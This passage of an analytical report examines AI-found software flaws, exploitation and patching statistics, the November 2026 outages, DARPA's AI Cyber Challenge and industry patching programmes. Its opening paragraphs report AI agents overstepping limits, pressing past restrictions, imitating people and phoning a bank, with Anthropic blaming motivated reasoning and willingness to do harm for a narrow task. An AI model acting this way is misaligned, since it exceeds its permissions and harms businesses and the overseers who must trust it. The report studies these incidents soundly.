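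Searches can miss cases too. Anthropic's first search covered only transcripts in which the company believed Claude might have had internet access. It missed a set in which Claude also had access, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only when staff were assembling records for METR in August. The wider search found all four incidents again and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, although the search relied on one Claude model to recognize misconduct by others.

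None of these figures applies directly to a business that uses an agent with ordinary safeguards and an internet connection. The banks' reports come from that setting but contain no numbers. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because if a bank detected 500 agents in September and 2,000 in October, customers might be using more agents or the bank might have become better at spotting them. The agents that imitate people best would not appear in either count.

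Field reports have the advantage of revealing behaviour that testers would not think to look for. Cohere's researchers chose a task and watched how the model handled it. Someone designing such a test probably would not have included an agent that telephones a bank's call centre.

### Finding the cause

Tests are usually better for finding out why an agent misbehaved, because researchers have a complete record and can rerun the task with one thing changed. Cohere did this and found that certain cues make suspicious addresses much more likely, but it could not explain the original event, because the explanation is probably in training data that only Alibaba has.

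Anthropic has both the transcripts and the training data. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributes the July incidents and the one at the UK institute to poor operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion. The other is a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Both seem plausible for an agent that keeps going when it meets a restriction, and neither has anything to do with where a model was made. But Anthropic has an interest in how its own product's failures are explained, so the independent review it planned with METR matters. The UK institute has also published a report on its test.

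A bank can't run this kind of investigation because it has a record only of what an agent did in an account. The company that runs the agent has the record of what the customer asked for. Showing that an agent overreached requires both records, and if the agent belongs to a criminal, there may be no company willing to help. The senators ask for continuous monitoring and independent audits, which would produce the right kind of records, but only for agents that search for vulnerabilities, not for assistants that check someone's bank statements.

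## Measurements of how fast flaws are exploited and fixed

Cantwell and Rounds offer no figures for their claim that American defences "are not keeping pace", but security companies collect a lot of relevant data. In 2025 organizations took longer to patch the flaws that attackers were already using, mainly because there were many more of them. The evidence that attackers have become faster is weaker. None of the data separates the effect of AI from other causes, and most of it ends before autumn 2026, when the PHP emergency and the wave of attacks in Japan took place.

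### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Researchers date the first exploitation of a flaw by the earliest evidence of an attack, because nobody sees the moment when an attacker first uses an exploit. They compare that date with the date the flaw entered the public CVE catalogue or the date the patch came out. Specialists call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before there is a patch.

In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to have used, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). For 23.43% of these, the evidence of exploitation dated from the day of publication or earlier, down from 28.93% in 2025. But the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation shortened from 120 days to 80.

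The counts behind a chart in the full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), help to explain this:

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (same day or earlier) | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication barely changed, from 38% of the 2025 flaws to 39% of the 2026 flaws. The median fell because a smaller share of the 2026 cases involved flaws that had been public for more than a year.

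Attackers can use AI to work out an exploit from a newly published patch, which could explain the rise from 9% to 15% in the second row. But the rise could also mean that more flaws became public before attacks on them began. The share exploited by publication day also goes up and down. It was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and the latest figure is back at that level.

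The length of such a list depends on who reports exploitation. Patchstack, which specializes in WordPress security, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws, more than anyone else. Garrity links much of the list's growth since 2024 to Patchstack and similar companies, which began cataloguing more flaws in WordPress add-ons. Other lists for the same six months are much shorter. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws, and CISA's official list has 82.

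The measured speed also depends heavily on which list is used. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list had fallen from 8.5 days to 5.0. This is far below VulnCheck's 80 days, probably because VulnCheck records many old flaws that CISA never lists. The fall may be partly due to CISA's staff adding entries more quickly.

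### The week before the patch

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, meaning exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

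A few very early attacks can lower a mean sharply. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, although defenders had a patch first in nine of the ten cases. Kutscher concludes from the figure that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", but the mean alone can't establish that.

Google's count of zero-days used by attackers shows no surge either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The true numbers must be higher, since the best-hidden attacks go unnoticed, but there is no obvious reason why including those would reverse the pattern.

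AI does not appear to have caused the long fall in Mandiant's figure either. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024, a year before Anthropic disclosed the Claude campaign. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures. Mandiant bases this on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, which cover only detected incidents.

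*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the telecoms company Verizon's announcement of its annual report on data breaches, says AI is shrinking the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours". Verizon gives no measurement to support this, and acknowledges that its data predates the latest models. Some attackers certainly exploit flaws within hours, but VulnCheck's median of 80 days suggests that this has not become normal.

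Garrity also checked whether attackers favour flaws that researchers found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the alarm about AI-assisted discovery.

That is a fair reading of the data, but it leaves out much of what worries the senators. Many of the 1,061 flaws were new, so attackers had little time to use them. The comparison is also based on how defenders found a flaw, not on whether attackers used AI to write the exploit. And the data ends in June, before ARTEX, the AI attack tool in the FBI's warning, became available.

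### How many flaws there are

The number of published flaws (CVEs) has grown much faster than the number that attackers exploit. Garrity counted 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited flaws. Exploited flaws were equivalent to 2.7% of new CVEs in late 2023 and 1.4% in early 2026. Some of the new flaws will be exploited later, since attackers often take months or years to start using a flaw.

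Flashpoint's total grew by only 8% over the same period, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the catalogue. Microsoft's monthly updates are a more striking sign of the load on defenders. The October 2026 update fixed a record of about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. AI is the most likely explanation for this eightfold rise, though the count does not show how each flaw was found.

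Published flaws are also only part of what AI has found. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its search of widely used software, and Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs. Some of the rest may be duplicates or false alarms, and others are presumably waiting for someone to check or fix them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames this kind of backlog, in which AI-generated reports arrived faster than people could check them, for the closure of two reporting programmes, the Internet Bug Bounty and the one for the data-transfer tool cURL.

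### How long organizations take to patch

Verizon's report has the best-known figures on patching, which CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarizes. They cover more than 13,000 organizations and only flaws on CISA's list, which attackers are known to have used:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
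| Listed flaws the median organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |

The senators' estimate of "weeks or months" is therefore accurate for a typical organization, even for the most urgent flaws. Slow patching also seems to be doing more damage. In 31% of the breaches Verizon examined in the year to October 2025, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, up from 20% the year before.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes findings from more than a billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine. Qualys, a company that scans customers' computers for flaws, supplied the records to Verizon. In 2025, 35% of affected machines still had a flaw four weeks after CISA listed it, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% seemed likely to keep it indefinitely.

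The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, but the number of cases grew by 78%, from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025. Combining these totals with the four-week percentages gives about 216 million cases closed within four weeks in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of 59%. Because the total number of cases grew faster, organizations still fell further behind.

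(Nine days and 43 days can both be right. Verizon measures how long an organization takes to patch a flaw fully. If a company fixes half its machines in nine days and the last one on day 43, the typical machine waits nine days and the company takes 43.)

These figures are the strongest support for "not keeping pace", but they do not show that AI was responsible. The number of cases also grows when Qualys scans more machines or when CISA lists a flaw in widely used software. Most of the data predates the point when AI began to produce flaws on the scale of Microsoft's October update, so the 2026 figures may well be worse.

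The Qualys data counts a server as unpatched even when a firewall rule blocks the attack, which makes defenders look more exposed than they are. It also omits organizations that never scan their computers. These organizations probably patch more slowly than those that pay Qualys to scan, so leaving them out probably makes defenders look less exposed.

The data does not quite support Abbasi's conclusion that no gradual investment in staff, tools or procedures can close the gap, and that organizations need automatic repair, which Qualys sells. Organizations patched faster each year from 2022 to 2024, and the best of them still do well by starting on dangerous flaws before CISA lists them.

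Because attackers use so few of the flaws that become public, choosing what to patch first is the easier remedy. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the order's criteria. That deadline is a fourteenth of Verizon's median. Garrity lists the criteria as evidence of exploitation, an attack that can be automated, a serious technical impact and exposure to the public internet.

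### An illustration: 10,000 servers

An invented example shows how much speed is worth. Suppose 10,000 servers have the same flaw and the patch comes out on day 0. Their owners install it at a steady rate, so that the number of unpatched servers halves every 30 days: 5,000 are left after 30 days and 2,500 after 60. A working exploit appears on day 1. From then on, each unprotected server adds one server-day of exposure for every day it waits. The total exposure is:

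E = N × (1 − b) × 2^(−a/h) × h / ln 2

Here N is the number of servers, h is the half-life in days, a is the day the exploit appears, and b is the share of servers behind a temporary block from that day. The term 2^(−a/h) is the share of servers still unpatched when the exploit appears, and h / ln 2 is the average number of days each of those servers then remains unpatched. With a half-life of 30 days and no block, the result is 10,000 × 0.977 × 43.3, or about 423,000 server-days.

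| Response | Exposure in server-days |
|---|---|
| Half-life of 30 days | 423,000 |
| Half-life of 30 days, with 80% of servers blocked from day 1 | 85,000 |
| Half-life of 3 days | 34,000 |
| Half-life of 3 days, with 80% of servers blocked from day 1 | 7,000 |

Patching ten times as fast cuts exposure by a factor of about twelve, because more servers also have the patch before the exploit appears. The temporary block cuts exposure by a factor of five without faster patching, and a firewall rule is usually much easier to apply than a patch.

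The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Servers that nobody patches.** With a constant half-life, almost every server gets the patch in the end. If instead 9% never did, as in the Qualys data, those 900 servers alone would add about 328,000 server-days in the first year, nearly ten times the total for fast patching.
- **Attacks before the patch.** If attackers start seven days early, as in Mandiant's average, all 10,000 servers are exposed for a week whatever their owners do. The totals become 503,000 server-days for slow patching and 113,000 for fast, so speed helps less.
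- **Blocks that fail.** Attackers may find a form of the malicious input that the rule does not recognize.
- **Differences between servers.** A day of exposure for a hospital's patient records counts the same as a day for an unused test machine.
- **Attackers who are already inside.** A patch closes the hole but does not remove an intruder who came through it earlier.

Exposure is also different from harm, because criminals may ignore an exposed server for a year or break into it within an hour. The calculation assumes that patching has no downsides, which is hard to believe after the events of November 2026.

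### The outages of 11 to 17 November

In a single week, failures hit email, air travel, banking and a classified government network. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, collected the explanations that the organizations gave:

| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
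| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights nationwide, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and transfers | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights | A system outage |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
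| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified messages | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that neither AI nor AI agents had caused its outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report one cyberattack, on an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has connected it with the outages.

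In the Fox Business interview, Clayton gave large-scale patching as a common explanation. Greig and Smalley report that he also said some systems had failed when they had to hand work over to another system.

#### What happened at the NSA

Clayton told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had kept some systems from coming back up, and said, "That is what has happened at the NSA today." CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* gives the same explanation, citing multiple sources. This explanation is compatible with "routine maintenance", since an agency might describe installing a patch that way.

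The disruption lasted three days. According to a source in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), staff arrived at staggered times because logging in put the most strain on the network. The source confirmed Clayton's account, but it was not known whether AI or a person had found the flaw. If it was one of the two PHP flaws of October, both AI and people helped find it.

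Two details cast some doubt on the idea that the repair was rushed. The emergency PHP patches had been out for 27 days by 17 November, so an agency installing them then was faster than Verizon's median but not rushing. And Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, quotes another person who said the network had been unstable for weeks. Weeks of patching could have caused the instability, but so could an older fault that the patch exposed.

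#### Whether patching explains the rest

Writing in The Next Web, Stanciuc describes a report in *The Washington Sun* that goes further than Clayton did. Three people familiar with private conversations said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI caused the week's outages. A congressional official said that organizations were trying to install many patches at once. Stanciuc notes that The Next Web had not verified the report.

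Bank executives and the NSA can describe their own systems but are poor sources on other organizations' systems. JPMorgan's software bug could have come with a patch. Microsoft traced its failure to a fix from the summer, months before the PHP alert, but did not say what the fix was for. The FAA reported only a malfunction. Apple blamed an update, but updates add features as well as close security holes.

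Patching is therefore well supported as the cause at the NSA, plausible at the banks and unproven elsewhere. This is consistent with the government's statement that the outages were unconnected, because two organizations can each break their own systems while patching without a fault spreading between them. Large systems also fail often enough that some of the seven outages may have coincided by chance.

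Clayton later broadened his explanation, telling CNN on 22 November that Americans should expect more outages as companies and agencies modernize ageing systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). Replacing old infrastructure is a much bigger job than installing urgent patches, and organizations would have to do it even if AI had never found a flaw.

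### How patching breaks services, and how to avoid it

A patch changes how a program behaves, which can break other programs that rely on the old behaviour, including the flaw. Installing it often means restarting the machine, which can cause other failures. A server that has run for two years may depend on a setting that somebody changed by hand and never saved, and restarting loses that setting. Systems may need to start in a particular order. When a service returns, thousands of users may log in at once and overload it.

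Haste makes each of these problems more likely, because people skip tests and install several patches together. If a bank's payments stop after it installs 40 patches in a night, it may have to search for the faulty one while customers wait, whereas after a single patch it would know what to remove. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials said after the outages that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. That pressure continued on the day the NSA's network failed, when US cyber authorities urged organizations to install a patch for a flaw that Calif had found with AI's help in Java, another very widely used programming language.

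The usual safeguards are to test the patch on a copy of the system and then install it in stages. The owner of the 10,000 servers might patch 100 first, watch them for a day or two and continue only if they still work. A fault that would have broken every server then takes down only 100, provided the owner can restore the old version.

Rarer faults are harder to catch. If a patch breaks one server in 200, a first group of 100 has a 61% chance of showing no problem at all. With a first group of 1,000, the chance falls below 1%, but a fault that breaks everything would then take down ten times as many machines. Owners therefore usually patch a small group first, then progressively larger ones. This still misses some faults, such as Microsoft's defect, which went unnoticed for months after the company began installing the fix. No organization can wait that long to see whether a security patch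 is safe.

Testing a patch also takes time, which increases exposure. If the owner in the example tests the patch for two days before installing it anywhere, exposure with a half-life of 30 days rises by about 5%, from 423,000 to 443,000 server-days. An organization that patches this slowly gains little by skipping the tests. With a half-life of 3 days, exposure rises by 55%, from 34,000 to 53,000 server-days, so the delay matters much more to organizations that already patch quickly.

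A temporary block removes most of that exposure. If it covers 80% of the servers from day 1, the fast organization can test for two days and still have only about 11,000 server-days of exposure, a third of what it would have with neither the block nor the tests. Blocks can also cause problems, such as rejecting legitimate visitors, but an owner can usually switch off a firewall rule more easily than remove a patch.

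Small organizations are the least able to test patches or set up temporary protection, because many have no spare system to test on and nobody to write the firewall rule. In May, members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked for federal help with both tasks where old systems or a shortage of security staff slow repairs.

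## Trials of AI that finds and fixes flaws

The senators' plan for faster patching depends on whether AI can correctly fix the software flaws it finds. So far, AI finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them. It can draft a patch within an hour, but many drafts are wrong. By early November 2026, developers had fixed about an eighth of the flaws reported in one large programme and just under a quarter in another.

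### From search to installation

A defensive AI system combines language models with older testing tools. The work has five steps:

1. The system searches a program for flaws. It runs the program on huge numbers of malformed inputs, a technique called fuzzing, while language models read the code for suspicious passages. The models also write inputs that random changes would almost never produce, such as a valid PDF file with one faulty form inside it.
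2. It confirms a flaw by finding an input that reliably makes the program crash or misbehave.
3. A model works out the cause from the crash report and the surrounding code, then writes a patch.
4. The system rebuilds the program, tries the bad input again and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model tries again. Some systems also fuzz the patched program or have another model review the change.
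5. Maintainers review the patch and release it, and the owners of affected computers install it.

Searching for flaws, confirming them and drafting patches now take minutes or hours. Tyler Nighswander of the security company Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can do in hours an assessment that used to take several people six months. The automatic tests are also quick, but they miss any mistake that nobody thought to test for. Someone still has to judge whether the patch is right, release it and install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), a progress report on the company's programme for securing important software with Claude Mythos, identified the human capacity to check, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck.

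### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The closest precedent for the senators' grand challenge is a two-year contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, with its counterpart for health research. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, and the final followed in August 2025.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the organizers' records and the teams' code. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, writing most of them by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. Each team's system then worked for about 143 hours without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, and both lost up to half their value with time. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score.

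The teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier they had found 37% and patched 25%. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average. (DARPA writes that the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those identified.)

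These totals include every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found, so they overstate what any single system could do. For instance, the winning system did not work on any of the challenges built on one Java library.

The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches on the day of the announcement. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, presumably because the organizers confirmed more after the final. The teams had patched 12 of the 25.

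DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report or a bundle linking these together, according to DARPA's results slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The cost per patched flaw was much higher, at about $6,600, because the seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models and DARPA counted 43 planted and 11 real flaws patched. One good system working alone would have cost less, since the teams often repaired the same flaws, but the $6,600 leaves out two years of development.

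#### How good the systems were

Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing without AI could detect 34 of the 63 under ideal conditions. Two simple coding agents, using a model from early 2025, each patched about half when the researchers gave them proof of the flaw. The finalists' systems did better than these basic tools on the harder cases, finding 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. But they failed on easy ones, often because a program was too big for the machine or a setting was wrong.

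Reliability largely decided the ranking. Team Atlanta, the winner, scored nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, mainly because its system kept running. The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, which came third, both stopped partway through the final. Another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. (Many of the study's researchers work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of Team Atlanta, but they report the winner's failures as well.)

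Most worryingly, when reviewers read the two simple agents' patches by hand, they found that 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong, although they had passed every automatic check. One patch stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at the edges. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that caused it. An attacker might still find a way around such a patch while the software's owner believes the problem is solved.

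Most of the finalists' systems were more accurate. Team Atlanta's patches were right 84% of the time and Trail of Bits' 79%. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting and had no wrong patches, though it also submitted fewer. Two other teams were right only 32% and 23% of the time, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so today's error rates are probably lower, but no comparable check by hand has been published for any later trial.

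#### What became of the tools

The finalists released their systems as open-source software, and DARPA offered another $1.4 million for using them on important real programs. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite. DARPA paid $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Since then the teams have kept finding flaws without prize money.

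The teams had built their systems for large cloud budgets, so small projects could not simply adopt them. OSS-CRS, which is meant to make the systems easier to reuse, joined the Open Source Security Foundation in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026). Hospitals and utilities have been even slower to adopt the tools.

### The large programmes of 2026

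Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. About 50 partners use Mythos on their own software, and Anthropic separately scans open-source projects. For the open-source scan, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which on 2 November stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
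| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The 94% confirmation rate covers only the findings that a firm has reviewed, a sixth of the total. It also counts flaws that somebody had already reported and ones the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some of these may be false alarms. Some confirmed flaws had not yet been reported, at least partly because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to send the reports.

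Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, and fewer than 2% of all the flaws Claude had found. In May, when they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, Anthropic said the number was low partly because the project was new. It expected many more patches as its 90-day limit for keeping flaws secret approached. Patching sped up, with the count rising from 202 in September, according to VulnCheck, to 629 in November, but new reports kept arriving, so the share patched stayed low.

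Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average almost certainly excludes the flaws still unpatched, which were then about 86% of the serious ones reported, and the programme was too new for any patch to have taken many months.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic's answer is a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first, each entry holds only a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that they have not changed. The ledger makes it hard to invent or rewrite findings afterwards, but it provides little information about the thousands of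 possible flaws that nobody has yet reviewed.

#### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, in which a Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on one project, using OpenAI's models to look for flaws. OpenAI stresses that people review the findings and help write the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed patches across 19 projects in the first week.

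By early November the programme covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had accepted 472 of these, which is 70% of the patches written and 23% of the reported issues, about twice Anthropic's share. Supplying a patch with the report probably explains some of the difference. But maintainers apply to join Patch the Planet, so they are more likely to have time for the results. The programme's "issues" may also include bugs that are not security flaws.

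Even here, two-thirds of the issues had no patch. Maintainers quoted on the site praise the reports as accurate and well explained, though Trail of Bits presumably chose the quotations. One maintainer said the programme found nine more vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had already been through a security audit and many AI searches. Another was pleased with the findings but added, "It will take us a while to get through them all."

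#### Companies that repair their own code

Repairs go much faster where paid staff maintain the software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Firefox is open source too, so paid staff probably explain the difference.

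The main results compare as follows:

| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| Anthropic's open-source scan | 37,966 | 6,009 | 629 |
| Patch the Planet | 2,055 | Not given separately | 472 |

A flaw counted as "patched" in the contest once a team had supplied a patch, but in the 2026 programmes only once maintainers had put the patch into their software. None of the figures shows how many computers have installed a patch.

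### Operation Patchlight

The senators want their grand challenge to build on *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP argues that the market leaves open-source software badly protected. A criminal can make millions from one flaw, while the benefit of fixing it is split among many users, who each gain little and can leave the work to others.

The first of the plan's two parts, called Fix, would use advanced AI to find and repair flaws in open-source code before attackers find them. AI companies would give maintainers early access to new models, free or at low cost. Non-profit organizations would receive $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027, partly to pay people to check flaws and patches by hand.

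The second part, Empower, would spend $1 billion on grants for AI tools that help hospitals, power plants and similar organizations defend themselves. IFP imagines an assistant that works alongside a system administrator, suggests changes when a new patch clashes with existing software and writes the documentation. AI companies would also have to provide at least $1 billion worth of free or discounted AI a year for five years.

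Apart from those contributions, the plan would cost $2.4 billion over three years, which could come from government, charities and industry. IFP wants the federal government to coordinate the effort but names no lead agency. It gives CISA a small role in accrediting the organizations that receive free AI, and suggests the Open Source Security Foundation's Alpha-Omega project as one group that could do the work on open-source code.

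Private companies have since started much of what Fix proposes, on a smaller budget. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic has promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. Most of this funding pays for AI, but the results of 2026 suggest that a shortage of people delays repairs more than a shortage of AI does. A federal programme would therefore add the most by paying people to review and write patches.

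Empower deals with delays in applying patches, which the private programmes barely address. IFP cites an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment. Even if AI cut the time to write a patch from two weeks to 45 minutes, a hospital with that delay would still be exposed for well over a year. But IFP would give the $1 billion to companies and non-profits that build tools, not to hospitals, and a hospital with nobody to supervise an AI assistant would gain little from having one. IFP does not estimate the cost of extra staff or of replacing equipment that is too old to patch.

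### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The senators also want to build on the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Capital One among its first members. Eight days after the launch, the alliance had more than 120 members. NVIDIA transferred it to the Linux Foundation in September. The Stack dates the transfer to 2 September, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 14 September.

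The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes the alliance's purpose as sharing AI models, tools and techniques that defenders can "inspect, adapt, trust, and control". In support of open tools, the Linux Foundation writes that defenders could not use closed models to respond to an attack on Hugging Face, and relied on open ones to analyse the attack and repair the damage. NVIDIA and several other members also have a commercial interest in open models, because companies that run their own models buy more chips and servers.

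The alliance's work so far consists mainly of tools and draft guidelines. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange for confidential reports of accidents and near misses with AI agents. Its staff would warn those affected and publish advice on recurring failures. NVIDIA's tools include OpenShell, which limits what an agent can see and do. Capital One and Visa have contributed tools for finding flaws. Members built some of this software before the alliance existed, and NVIDIA gives no count of flaws the alliance has helped to fix.

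The senators mention the alliance under their first priority, securing existing software, but most of this work fits their second, securing AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance, but both take part in Akrites, another Linux Foundation project that seems a closer match for the first priority. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June, announcing a shared response team and a single process for disclosing flaws in critical open-source software. A shared process could spare maintainers from receiving reports of the same flaw from several AI companies in different formats.

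### How to measure the grand challenge

The senators propose measuring the time to effective protection. DARPA's contest measured only the early part of that time because it ended when a system submitted a patch. Nobody had to persuade a maintainer to accept the patch or a hospital to install it. A grand challenge that includes installation would be much more useful, but NIST would have to settle several definitions first.

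#### When the clock starts

Suppose an AI model flags a possible flaw on 1 June, and a researcher confirms it on 20 June. The maintainers receive a report on 1 July and release a patch on 15 July, which a hospital installs on 30 August. The time to protection is 90, 71, 60 or 46 days, depending on whether it is counted from the flag, the confirmation, the report or the patch.

The best starting date is probably when a flaw is first flagged, counting only flaws that somebody later confirms. Measuring from the report would hide how long confirmed flaws wait before anyone tells the maintainers, a delay visible in Anthropic's figures. Measuring from confirmation would reward a programme for confirming flaws late. Participants could register each finding as a hash on the day they make it, much as Anthropic does in its ledger, without revealing the flaw. But Anthropic takes the dates in its ledger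 from its own records, and some are earlier than the hash, so NIST would need an independent body to stamp the date.

#### What counts as protected

Patching one computer doesn't make a hospital safe, so NIST would have to choose a threshold, such as 95% of the exposed machines, and decide whether to count machines that can no longer receive patches. If those machines are not counted, an organization could improve its result by declaring its worst equipment obsolete.

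A temporary block should count only if it works against more than one version of the attack. In DARPA's contest, the organizers tested each patch against the proofs from every team, not only its own team's. NIST could test firewall rules the same way.

Calculations of how long flaws take to fix need to include those that nobody has fixed. Otherwise, a programme can look excellent even if most of the flaws it reported are still open. Suppose a programme reports 100 flaws, and maintainers fix 12 of them in two weeks each but have not fixed the other 88 after 90 days. The average time for the fixed flaws is 14 days, but the median for all 100 is more than 90 days.

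#### How to score a faulty patch

If a hospital installs a patch on day 5, removes it on day 8 because it stopped the pharmacy's computers, and installs a corrected one on day 20, the trial should record the time to protection as 20 days and report the stoppage separately. Otherwise a system could score well by releasing bad patches quickly.

DARPA was lenient about mistakes because it wanted teams to experiment. A system that was right only half the time lost 6% of its score for a challenge. That penalty is far too small for a programme that changes live systems in hospitals and power stations.

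Automatic tests would also miss many of the mistakes, so people would have to read at least a sample of the patches. In Zhang and colleagues' study, checking about 110 patches by hand took two person-weeks. At that rate, 5,000 patches would take about 90 person-weeks, which a federal programme could easily staff. Patches to unfamiliar or specialized software would probably take longer.

#### Faster than what?

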